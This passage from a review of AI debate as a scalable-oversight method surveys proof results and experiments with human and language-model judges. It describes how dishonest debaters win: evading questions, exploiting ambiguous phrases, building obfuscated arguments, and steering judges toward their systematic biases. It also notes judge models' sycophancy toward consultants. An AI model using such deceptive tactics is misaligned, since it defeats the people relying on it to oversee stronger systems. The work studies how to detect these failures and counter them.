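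She contrasted an argument about a test for whether a number is prime with an obfuscated argument about factoring a number. In the first case, the debaters understand the subject well enough to see quickly whether a proposed lemma is true, and they would know where to look for a flaw. In the second, they would not know where to look. A judge should be able to trust a long argument of the first kind, even if every step has to be correct. But prover-estimator debate doesn't account for what the debaters would know, and it rejects both arguments as unstable. Barnes pointed out that this excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs all its steps.

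Her objection is right about those examples, but the protocol still improves on the 2018 game. In that game a liar could win with an obfuscated argument, whereas the main risk now is that an honest debater loses with a delicate one. A developer would much prefer the second failure, although it could make debate of little use on questions where only a long chain of reasoning supports the true answer.

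Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, have since shown that this limit applies to more than one protocol. In their FBS debate, Alice breaks a claim into parts and states whether each is true. Bob can either object that her argument is too sensitive to errors, and she loses if he is right, or pick a part at random for the next round. He doesn't have to know which parts are false.

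Suppose that a claim counts as true if most published papers on it are correct and support it, and Alice says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she must have lied about at least a sixth of all the papers. That is at least a quarter of the papers she relies on, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a bad one at random. The rules forbid arguments as fragile as one that relies on 50 papers out of 99, where a single bad paper would overturn the result and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

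Li and colleagues measure fragility with a number from complexity theory, fractional block sensitivity, which is 4 in the two-thirds example. If an argument has *d* levels and sensitivity ρ at each level, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ*ᵈ*. With a sensitivity of 4 and five levels, this minimum is one in 1,024, so about 3,000 debates would give him a 95% chance of catching the lie. That is a lot of work, but far less than examining all 9.5 billion leaves of a tree with 99 branches at each step.

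The new version removes several weaknesses of the 2025 protocol. It works on every question, not just on average, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues expect this kind of equilibrium to be much easier to reach in training. Bob can also be much weaker than Alice, because he only has to understand the structure of her argument.

It covers exactly the same stable arguments as before, though. Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box that it can question but not look inside, as all earlier theoretical work on debate did. To design a protocol that accepts the delicate arguments Barnes cares about, theorists would have to learn something about how people judge or make use of what the debaters can work out.

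Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, faced much the same barrier with a different approach. They doubt that two AI systems will be equally able and that one of them will be truthful, so they use a single system that must prove its answer to a weak verifier. Earlier work had shown that this can't be done efficiently for every problem when human judgment is a black box, because the verifier must check every judgment if the answer depends on all of them being right. The paper's protocols work if the answer stays the same when a small fraction of judgments are wrong. If that fraction is 1%, the verifier needs to check on the order of a hundred judgments. However, the system must lay out the computation explicitly at the start, whereas a debate can break down a problem as it goes.

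These results assume that the players use the right strategies, which training still has to produce. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) gives an efficient method for approaching equilibrium in zero-sum games with too many strategies to list. It does this by keeping each player's regret low, meaning that the player does nearly as well as the best single strategy would have done in hindsight. The method depends on a subroutine that solves an optimisation problem on request, and ordinary neural-network training is not guaranteed to solve it.

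### Theory for judges who make mistakes

Asking a judge the same question several times can reduce the effect of random mistakes. If a judge is wrong 1% of the time and each mistake is independent, the majority of three answers will be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. The 2023 work on doubly-efficient debate covers judges who make random mistakes like these, and the theorists wrote a version of that proof for the proof checker Lean. Asking again doesn't help with the judge who thinks 1,001 is prime, because that mistake is systematic.

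*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the UK AI Security Institute, assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. It proposes letting Bob choose a rule for overturning the judge's answers on that fraction of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can then win only with an argument that would survive errors on any set of questions that size.

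With an allowance of 1% on the 1,024 numbers, Alice can no longer defend the claim that exactly 172 are prime, since Bob can change the total by overturning one answer. But she can still defend the claim that fewer than 200 are prime, because ten changes would raise the count only to 182. The requirement resembles stability, but it is meant to protect against the judge's errors rather than to catch Alice's.

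The 1% error rate depends on which questions are counted. People may be right about 99% of the questions they normally meet, while trained debaters lead them to strange questions that fall almost entirely within the other 1%. Researchers can see which questions the debaters reach, but they would still have to assume an error rate for them. A commenter asked how anyone could verify that rate without knowing the right answers. One suggestion in reply was to pay larger teams of experts for more careful answers. Another was to raise the allowance for error until it starts to obstruct useful work and then lower it a little, which would base the safety margin on what is practical.

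Systematic errors are also a problem for prover-estimator debate. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, imagined judges who find gloomy claims improbable and cheerful ones probable. Alice writes the subclaims, so she can word them to make the judge's probabilities inconsistent. Bob then loses whether he matches the judge or stays consistent. Irving agreed that this kind of bias was a big issue. He added that it can ruin the result even if somebody works through every branch of the argument, in which case no rule for choosing branches would be enough.

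Voudouris, Witte and Akata reached a similar conclusion in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). Carro and colleagues report that the paper showed how systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and suggested replacing the single judge with a varied jury. The jurors must make different mistakes, because a larger jury with a shared bias will still reach the wrong verdict. Carro and colleagues tested the idea with panels of language models and found that discussion helped a varied panel of seven but not a uniform one. However, their debaters argued for fixed statements rather than searching for the claims most likely to fool the jury, which was what worried Voudouris and colleagues.

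Other theoretical work reduces the time that debate requires of the judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. They represent the computation behind a claim as a circuit of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that is wrong. The judge then reads that gate's number, its output and its two inputs. This comes to only 23 bits for a circuit with about a million gates, because the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the circuit's size. They proved that this logarithmic growth is enough for everything that efficient debate can decide.

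It is encouraging that the judge needs to read so little, but bits are an odd measure of human effort, since a person might need a day to settle one yes-or-no question. The theorem also assumes, once again, all-powerful debaters and a judge who never errs. Each bit matters more when the judge reads fewer of them, and with 23 bits a single mistake can reverse the verdict.

FBS debate has the same weakness. Alice's argument may survive several misjudged leaves, but each debate ends at a single leaf, and a dishonest Bob could ignore the sampling rule and steer the debate to one the judge gets wrong. Software could probably draw the sample instead of Bob, since the probabilities depend only on the visible structure of the argument. Stability would then limit how many lies a dishonest Alice could hide where the judge would miss them. Li and colleagues do not analyse this case.

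### Which assumptions remain

| Assumption | Results that need it | Has later theory weakened it? |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters have unlimited computing power | 2018 theorem; Debate Query Complexity; the 2025 rule for systematic error | Yes. Doubly-efficient, prover-estimator and FBS debate work without it |
| The honest debater can find the flaw | 2018 theorem; Debate Query Complexity; doubly-efficient debate, where every step is written out | Yes, for stable arguments, in prover-estimator and FBS debate |
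| Someone can write out the whole argument | Doubly-efficient debate | Yes. Prover-estimator and FBS debate follow one path at a time |
| The debaters have similar abilities | Prover-estimator debate | Yes. In FBS debate a weaker Bob can catch a stronger Alice |
| The truth has a stable argument | Prover-estimator and FBS debate, for an honest Alice to win | No. Li and colleagues proved that some such limit is unavoidable with a black-box judge |
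| Pieces of evidence are independent | Prover-estimator debate, when voting provides the stability | No |
| The judge is right about the last step | All the debate protocols | Partly. Theory covers random noise, and limited systematic error if debaters have unlimited power |
| Training finds the right strategies | All of them, as methods of training | Partly. FBS debate has an easier equilibrium to aim for |

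The 2018 theorem does idealise its debaters, but this is no longer true of the theory in general. By October 2026, theorists could prove results without assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power, or even that the honest debater can find the flaw in an opponent's argument. They still had to assume that the truth has a stable argument, and it is not known how often it does outside mathematics.

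The charge of idealization is much stronger against the theory's judges than against its debaters. No result yet combines realistic debaters with a judge who makes systematic mistakes that a debater can learn to exploit. To produce one, theorists need to know which mistakes people make, how widely people share them, and whether trained debaters will find them, and they can't learn any of this from a proof.

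## What did experiments with human judges reveal?

In the second half of 2019, researchers at OpenAI ran the first sustained study of what goes wrong when people judge debates. Their work is the best precedent for the claim that experiments find failures before theory does, although it used no language models.

### Physics debates at OpenAI

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe debates in which people played both debaters and the judge. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but are easy to get wrong. The debaters, who stood in for advanced AI systems, understood the physics, and the judge did not. In one problem, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the judge has to say whether the water level will rise, fall or stay the same when the ice melts. One debater honestly defended the right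 answer and the other defended a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

The researchers first planned a more conventional experiment, in which debaters would exchange free-form statements of up to 350 characters and online workers would judge large numbers of transcripts. The researchers would compare the workers' accuracy with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong. But the workers rushed, so the researchers brought in capable, motivated judges who could question the debaters and who spent about an hour on the task. The debates still didn't work reliably. The researchers then stopped looking for small statistical differences and took an approach closer to engineering. They ran debates, worked out how the dishonest debater was succeeding,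 changed the rules and tried again.

The first problem was evasion. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them or asked new ones to regain control of the conversation, and judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer. The researchers responded with a stricter format. Each debater stated a few short claims, the opponent objected to some of them, and the next round dealt with only one disputed claim. The judge's verdict on the last round decided the whole debate.

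The stricter format made a second problem worse, because a short claim taken out of context can mean several things. One dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from the iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. Each step was true under one meaning of "the iceberg", but no single meaning made both true. If the opponent denied that the displacement increased, the debater could take "the iceberg" to mean only the ice, and if the opponent denied that the water would spill, the debater could take it to mean the ice and the air together.

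The researchers dealt with this through cross-examination. The opponent may question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. The copy has no record of which part of the argument the opponent has since attacked, so it has to settle on one meaning or contradict itself. Saving a copy is possible with a model but not with a person, so the human trials could only approximate the rule. For example, players might replay the debate from an earlier point if an answer surprised the opponent.

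In an interview with Filan (2021) on the podcast AXRP, Barnes explained where the idea came from. People playing the game had found a problem, and she had been trying to solve it by making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, which was hopeless. Christiano mentioned the difficulty to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Voss suggested questioning a version of the debater that lacked the later information, which fixed the problem.

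More rules followed. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, listed them in December 2020:

| What went wrong | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| The liar evades questions | Each round deals with one disputed claim |
| The liar changes the meaning of a phrase | The opponent can cross-examine an earlier copy |
| Every claim is true, but together they mislead | Debaters can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
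| The liar keeps returning to the same question | Choosing the next claim costs a little of the chooser's score |
| The liar says 99.99% when the honest figure is 98%, and usually looks better | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities, not for wins |
| Judges are careless | Judges must pass a reasoning test and get at least one easy physics problem wrong |

The rule that addressed the first problem caused the fourth. Once debaters could choose where the argument went next, a liar could keep it going in circles. This sequence of failures and repairs would have been hard to foresee without playing the game. However, neither write-up reports how often judges reached the right answer under the final rules, so the repairs may have been less effective than they appear.

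### How obfuscated arguments came to light

The researchers had no fix for obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can find the flaw. In an early example, Barnes played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water further. She was sure that, without friction, the jets would be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual-motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle (pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster) to argue that the pressure differed between the pipes. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the flaw.

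By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct such an argument for every physics question they had studied. In their method, the liar starts with a subclaim that an honest debater might plausibly make. The subclaim should probably be true if the liar's answer is right, and have about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The liar argues that the subclaim is true and that it supports the answer, then defends both claims in the same way. After many repetitions, the liar is either defending something true or has introduced enough false assumptions to support almost anything. The liar doesn't need to know which assumptions are false.

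Debaters did evade questions and exploit ambiguous phrases, but the evidence on obfuscation is more mixed. Irving and others had pointed out several years earlier that perfect play might require more computation than the debaters had. Barnes and Christiano claimed to add only the observation that, in ordinary-language debates between people, a dishonest debater could frequently create this situation and make it look like honest play. When a reader asked whether they had shown the arguments to other experts to see if they could find the flaws, the answer was "Not systematically". Barnes told Filan that her group had written a number of these arguments and "eyeballed" them. She was pessimistic herself, but she didn't think they had established the problem firmly enough that other people should believe in it.

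Theorists knew before the experiments that this failure was possible, but a small group of people became convinced by playing the game that it was common. This was valuable because it turned a remark about computational limits into a problem that theorists spent years trying to solve. However, the evidence was closer to worked examples than to a controlled trial.

The physics debates also showed how much precision the rules required of the judge. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments, and each soon ran to more than 20 claims. Among the smallest claims, the largest disagreement was between a probability of about 100% and one of 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which they thought was probably unreasonable. In a proof, the judge is an algorithm that can easily distinguish 96% from 99%.

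### Skilled debaters and a hidden story

Later experiments used questions with an answer key. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested one-turn and then two-turn debates on hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts from the QuALITY dataset. According to Carro and colleagues, short debates without full access to the information did not make judges more accurate. One-turn debates leave no chance to rebut a lie, and rebuttal is what is supposed to make debate work.

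Michael and colleagues used the same dataset but let the judge decide when to stop. They recruited 19 people at New York University, including 12 undergraduates from its debating team, to serve as both debaters and judges. The debaters could read a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters, and in each turn they could show the judge up to 250 characters of quotations from it, which the software marked as genuine. After every round the judge gave a probability for each of two answers, then either stopped or took a small penalty to continue. Because the stories were fiction, judges started with little evidence for either answer, and in 91% of debates their opening probability was between 45% and 55%.

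Judges reached the right answer in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies. Michael and colleagues estimated that 92.5% was about the best anyone could do, because some questions were ambiguous or faulty. Debates were also shorter and revealed less of the story. They averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancies. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers collected data from February to August 2023 but developed the consultancy baseline only in June, and the participants changed over those months.

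Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. GPT-4 ignored its opponent's points and reused its own quotations. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who chose the right answer 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong one, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Anyone who ran only the language-model half of this experiment in 2023 would have concluded that debate made no difference.

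Michael and colleagues then examined every wrong verdict, from about 25 debates and 25 consultancies, to find out what had happened. A verdict could have more than one cause. In 38% of the debates that went wrong, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 29% the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition that the judge already had. In 25% the judge had stopped after a single round, before either debater could answer the other's opening statement. In 46% the honest debater had failed to use important evidence.

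Several of these errors have simple remedies, such as making the judge wait for another round. More skilled debaters would also use the evidence better, although the dishonest ones would lie better too. The two best judges were right in all 36 of their combined debates, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Proofs about debate assume one judge of fixed ability, but a developer could select and train judges. Judges were overconfident when they felt most certain, though, and were right 88% of the time when they put their confidence at 95% or more.

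The experiment also didn't follow the rule that a debater caught lying should lose. Michael and colleagues didn't ask judges to punish every exposed lie as severely as possible, because honest debaters said false things when they misread the story. At least one honest debater lied on purpose, thinking it would help the true answer win. Judges still tended to turn against anyone they caught in an obvious lie.

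### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people hold stronger views than they do on the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. From 650 candidates, the researchers selected 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. One copy of GPT-4o argued for each claim and another against it over three rounds, citing reference material, and the judge could question them.

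Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points both for judges with mainstream beliefs and for sceptics. Consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate (63.4% to 56.0%) and sceptics more accurate (59.3% to 64.3%). As a result, mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, compared with 4.7 points for sceptics, and Rahman and colleagues emphasise this gap when they say that debate helped mainstream judges most. When a consultant argued against a correct first answer, only 39.5% of mainstream judges still gave that answer afterwards, compared with 60.9% of sceptics. Perhaps sceptics are warier of a lone adviser, which would be a useful trait in a judge.

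Judges' stated confidence was inaccurate in both conditions. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, an average of squared errors. Lower scores are better, and a person who always says 50% gets 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, in which they talked to a single adviser. They would have scored better in the consultancies by always saying 50%.

In 2026, Carro and colleagues ran a larger study, with 507 people who each took part in only one session. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and lab-grown embryo models, and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Participants chose a statement and said how confident they were, then read the debate and chose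 again.

Among the 92 people in the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, as 19 people went from wrong to right and four went from right to wrong. Consultancy changed more people's answers but did not improve accuracy. Of the 80 people in that group, 16 went from wrong to right and 18 went from right to wrong, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a bigger rise than in the debate group.

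Debate helped most when people started with a false general belief about the topic. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, while accuracy among people with a true general belief rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Random guessing would also have moved the first group towards 50%, but it would not have improved the second group's accuracy. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic. Their accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered beforehand, but this difference could easily be chance.

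The gain of 16 points is probably an overestimate. Two other groups read debates in the same way before discussing them, and accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. Neither rise was statistically significant. The average gain over all three groups is about ten points, which seems a fairer estimate.

Carro and colleagues also combined judges' verdicts. They sorted 216 participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and calculated how each group would have voted, although its members never voted together. A simple majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, a gain of two groups each time. The 65.3% was the highest final accuracy that people reached in the study. When people did discuss a debate with each other, accuracy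 barely changed (63.0% to 62.2%) while confidence kept rising.

### Why the gains differ

| | Michael and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues | Carro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Skilled people | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| What debaters can show | Verified quotations | Cited references | Their own assertions |
| Judge can question debaters | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accuracy before debate | Near 50% | 63.2% | 41.3% |
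| Accuracy after debate | 84% | 70.1% | 57.6% |
| Accuracy after consultancy | 74% | 60.0% | 48.8% |

Debate finished nine or ten points ahead of consultancy in all three studies, which is more consistent than one might expect from such different designs. This consistency is weak evidence for debate, however, because the figures exclude Michael and colleagues' GPT-4 debates, the gap in the most recent study could be due to chance given the size of its groups, and consultancy is an easy baseline to beat.

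The final accuracy varies much more, from 84% to 57.6%, most likely because the judges differed in what they could check. Neither side can fake a quotation from the story, just as neither could fake a revealed pixel in the 2018 picture game. Carro and colleagues' judges had no such evidence. In a debate about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s, the honest debater pointed out that Concorde had begun commercial service in 1976. Its opponent maintained that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist". A judge who had never heard of Concorde couldn't tell from the text which debater was making things up, and had no chance to ask.

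This matters for theory as well as for experiments, because every proof about debate assumes that the debate ends with a question the judge can answer. In the physics debates, the researchers worked hard to narrow each argument to such a question. A debate with three fixed turns of 100 words may never reach one. The result is therefore only weak evidence about what a well-designed debate could achieve, though it may realistically reflect what happens when people read two chatbots contradicting each other.

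### People and models as judges

Rahman and colleagues also used language models as judges. Models given a human persona, with a demographic profile and a set of beliefs about COVID-19, were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for models without a persona. Carro and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. According to their paper's title, people correct their judgments through debate but weaker AI models do not.

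Much of the disagreement disappears once final accuracy is separated from improvement. Carro and colleagues' models were usually more accurate than people, both before and after the debate, because they already knew most of the answers. The models had less to learn:

| Judge | No assigned belief, before → after debate | Assigned belief, false for half of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
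| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |

The only statistically significant changes in the table are gains by GPT-5.2 without an assigned belief, and by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro with one. The title is therefore too sweeping, though it fits the small open models better. Gemma 3 4B, for example, fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after reading the debate, which is no better than chance. Several of the larger judges were also not much weaker than the debater, which is not the situation debate is meant for.

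The other big difference is that Carro and colleagues assigned the models false beliefs to create judges who started out wrong. Debate then tended to reinforce the false belief in some of them. Among the models given a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% and GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, whereas people with false beliefs of their own more than doubled their accuracy. But the models had been told to answer authentically from the assigned point of view, and also to change it if the reasons were strong enough. A model that kept its false belief may have just been playing its assigned role. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that their assigned beliefs may have overridden the models' knowledge more than Rahman and colleagues' personas did.

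The two studies also gave the judges different material. Rahman and colleagues' debaters brought in references, while Carro and colleagues' debaters mostly told the models things their training data had probably already covered. Neither result shows how a model would judge a question when it doesn't know the answer and has picked up a mistaken view in training. That is the important case for oversight, and prompting a model to be wrong is a doubtful substitute for it.

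When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus after a debate, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the drop came from panels where two of the three judges had started with the true belief, although these panels should have been the most reliable. In discussions without a forced consensus, a judge in the minority was about three times as likely to switch as one in the majority, and judges who had been given the true belief switched more often than those who had been given the false one.

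### Liars without training

None of these debaters was trained to win by reinforcement learning. The students at New York University came closest to such training, since they learned the correct answer after every debate, competed on leaderboards for months and could adjust their tactics. Even so, Michael and colleagues warned that the judges' high accuracy might partly reflect dishonest debaters who gave up too easily or never found the best strategy. Reading the transcripts can't settle this, because the reader would have to invent a better lie and then guess whether the judge would have believed it.

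The language models had a different handicap, because developers train them to be truthful. Carro and colleagues had to instruct their debaters to defend assigned positions so that the two sides wouldn't drift towards agreement. They also fixed the false statements in advance, so their results provide little evidence about the worst case.

Human trials, like experiments on today's models, are therefore better at showing that a set of debate rules fails than that it works. When Filan asked how anyone could become confident in rules that people had failed to break, Barnes said she didn't expect strong assurance but hoped for principled arguments that the rules exclude whole classes of dishonest strategy. Such arguments would have to come from theory. Michael and colleagues wanted to put much more pressure on the debaters, and thought this might become practical only with AI systems that can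 debate well.

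## What did experiments with untrained language models reveal?

Once language models could argue competently, researchers could run thousands of debates without recruiting human debaters. In most of these experiments, they used existing models without further training, and they usually measured how often a judge picked the right answer.

### Persuasive debaters and a hidden story

When Michael and colleagues had GPT-4 argue before human judges in 2023, debate did no better than consultancy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got a much better result for debate with the same kind of science-fiction story. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read a story and defended different answers to a question about it over three rounds. As in 2023, the judge saw only their arguments and verified quotations. Debates and consultancies had the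 same 900-word limit.

| Judge's accuracy | Question alone | After consultancy | After debate | With the full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% |

People's accuracy after consultancy was close to the 80% that Michael and colleagues had found, so the improvement was in accuracy after debate. Better debaters are probably the main reason. Khan and colleagues used best-of-16, in which the model writes 16 arguments for each turn. A second model, which has not read the story, then picks the one most likely to persuade the judge. They also fixed the number of rounds, so judges couldn't stop too early as some had in 2023.

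Best-of-16 needs no answer key, so it suits questions whose answers nobody can check, but it might help liars as much as honest debaters. To find out, Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among 20 versions of the debaters and rated them with Elo scores, the system used in chess. Every version was more persuasive when it defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive versions. Judges were also more accurate when two copies of a highly rated debater argued. With consultants, though, judges became less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest that chatbots already defend the truth well because developers train them to, so searching for better arguments mostly improves their lies. Their paper won a best-paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play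 Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) later trained debaters to test whether better debating makes judges more accurate.

The model judge's 54% accuracy after consultancy reflects the judge's gullibility more than the consultancy format. Khan and colleagues ran each consultancy twice, once for each answer, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score exactly 50%. At 54%, the model judge believed honest consultants only 8 percentage points more often than dishonest ones. For human judges, the difference was 56 points. Khan and colleagues suspected the model judge of "sycophantic tendencies towards consultants" because its accuracy improved when the consultancy went on for longer. Debate's 22-point lead with the model judge therefore partly reflects that judge's gullibility, and the 10-point lead with human judges is a better guide to debate's advantage over consultancy.

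It is also unclear how much the arguments contributed. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the model judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. Extra rounds didn't help either, and a weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did noticeably worse after the second round. Kenton and colleagues concluded that verified quotations might account for most of the benefit, and doubted that such a tool would exist for the questions people will most need help with. Khan and colleagues acknowledged that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could make up a different story and the judge would have no way of knowing.

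### Three expectations on nine tasks

Hiding a story from the judge is an artificial handicap, because people supervising very capable AI systems may be able to see everything relevant and still fail to understand it. Kenton and colleagues therefore ran their 2024 experiments on nine tasks. In three, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, nothing was hidden, and the tasks covered exam questions, school mathematics, logic puzzles, common misconceptions, graduate-level science and questions with pictures. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models.

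Debate beat consultancy across all the tasks. Shah and colleagues, reporting for the same Google DeepMind team, nevertheless emphasised three expectations that the results had challenged:

| Expectation | What the experiments found |
|---|---|
| If a text is hidden, a debate should help the judge about as much as reading the text | Every judge did best by reading the article. Debate was better than having no article, except for the weakest judge, Gemma 7B |
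| If nothing is hidden, a weak judge should do better with a debate than alone | GPT-3.5 did better and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse |
| Stronger debaters should make judges more accurate | They did so slightly when a text was hidden, with little difference otherwise |

The expectation about hidden texts rests on an honest debater's ability to quote whatever settles the question and expose any misleading quotation from the other side. Khan and colleagues' human judges came close to this ideal, answering 88% of questions correctly after a debate, compared with 89% for people who had read the story. But the study kept only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly, so the true gap was probably wider. The model judge fell more than 16 points short. At least on this task, much of the shortfall seems to depend on who is judging.

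Shah and colleagues summarised the tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge by saying that debate did not help weak judges. The paper's results are slightly more favourable. GPT-3.5 gained from debate (*p* = 0.037), and chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time. With four judges, though, chance would produce at least one such result about one time in seven. Kenton and colleagues considered two of the judges uninformative, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself rather than a stronger model.

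How stronger debaters affect the judge matters most in the long run, because debate is supposed to keep working as AI systems improve. For that to happen, better debaters must help the judge at least as much as weaker ones do. Kenton and colleagues found that best-of-4 sampling made debaters more persuasive without making judges significantly more accurate. This result probably differs from that of Khan and colleagues because judges depend on debaters for facts when a text is hidden, so a debater who finds better passages makes a large difference. When the judge can already see everything, a better debater can help only by improving the judge's reasoning, which is harder.

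### Bad judges or bad debaters?

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind blamed the judges after reading 24 debates in which their best judge had picked the wrong answer. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had identified the flaw in the other side's argument. The causes were less clear in the other 12, which were about common misconceptions. Six of those questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater had picked a reading that suited its answer. The rest included two debates in which the honest debater performed poorly and two in which the judge let the dishonest debater draw its attention to only part of the question.

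Two obvious ways to improve the judge failed. Showing it examples of other debates made no significant difference, and asking it to reason step by step before deciding usually made it worse or had no effect. Kenton and colleagues suspected that models are unfamiliar with weighing two arguments because developers train them mainly to answer questions. The team next planned to train the judges to imitate human judges better before training any debaters.

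This diagnosis depends on a small number of failures from two tasks. Khan and colleagues read every debate in which a human judge had chosen wrongly and blamed the debaters rather than the judge, because the honest side had usually picked poor quotations. The two findings are consistent if a poor judge limited the results in one experiment and the debaters limited them in Khan's, where careful people did the judging. To learn whether debate works, researchers would need to fix both the judge and the debaters.

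Another problem was that chatbots trained to be truthful often defend falsehoods badly. In a project at New York University, people who could not program judged debates about what a piece of code would output. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* reports that the researchers dropped the project chiefly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus would not argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions. A model that argues badly for a wrong answer makes a debate too easy for the honest side and a consultancy too easy for the judge. Researchers can avoid the problem by letting each model defend the answer it would give on its own.

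### A critic who may agree

Elasky and Nakasako tested debate with untrained language models in early 2026, using programming tasks and ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule for transforming coloured grids. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons and better in only one. Showing the judge the proposed answers without any arguments nearly always worked at least as well as debate.

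In one version, two copies of GPT-5-mini each wrote a program, and GPT-5-nano judged whether each program was correct. It could accept both or neither. The judge accepted 30% of wrong programs when it saw only the code, 39% after each copy defended its own program separately (consultancy), and 90% after the two copies debated. Elasky and Nakasako think that two confident debaters, each with an answer to the other's objections, made the judge think one of them must be right. When both programs were wrong, the judge reached the correct verdict only 11% of the time after debate, compared with 62% after consultancy.

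Elasky and colleagues then tried a simpler format with more capable models. A proposer writes and defends an answer. A critic, another copy of the same model, decides whether to agree and gives its reasons. A weaker model, which can see the whole problem, judges the answer. In the consultancy used for comparison, the proposer defends the same answer without a critic.

The experiments measured judges with macro-F1, which averages a judge's separate scores on right and wrong answers, so that a judge can't do well by accepting everything. Debate raised this score by about 16 points when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6 on logic puzzles, and by 14 points when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also added 14 points for a large pair of Qwen models on programming, but only 7 under a simpler prompt. Two weaker pairs showed no gain. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong answers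 they would otherwise have accepted. Accepting wrong answers matters most in training, where it means rewarding them.

The models in every pair were better at checking answers than at producing them, so this common explanation for why critics help cannot account for the two failures. Elasky and colleagues found a better explanation, which is that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge then checked what the critic said.

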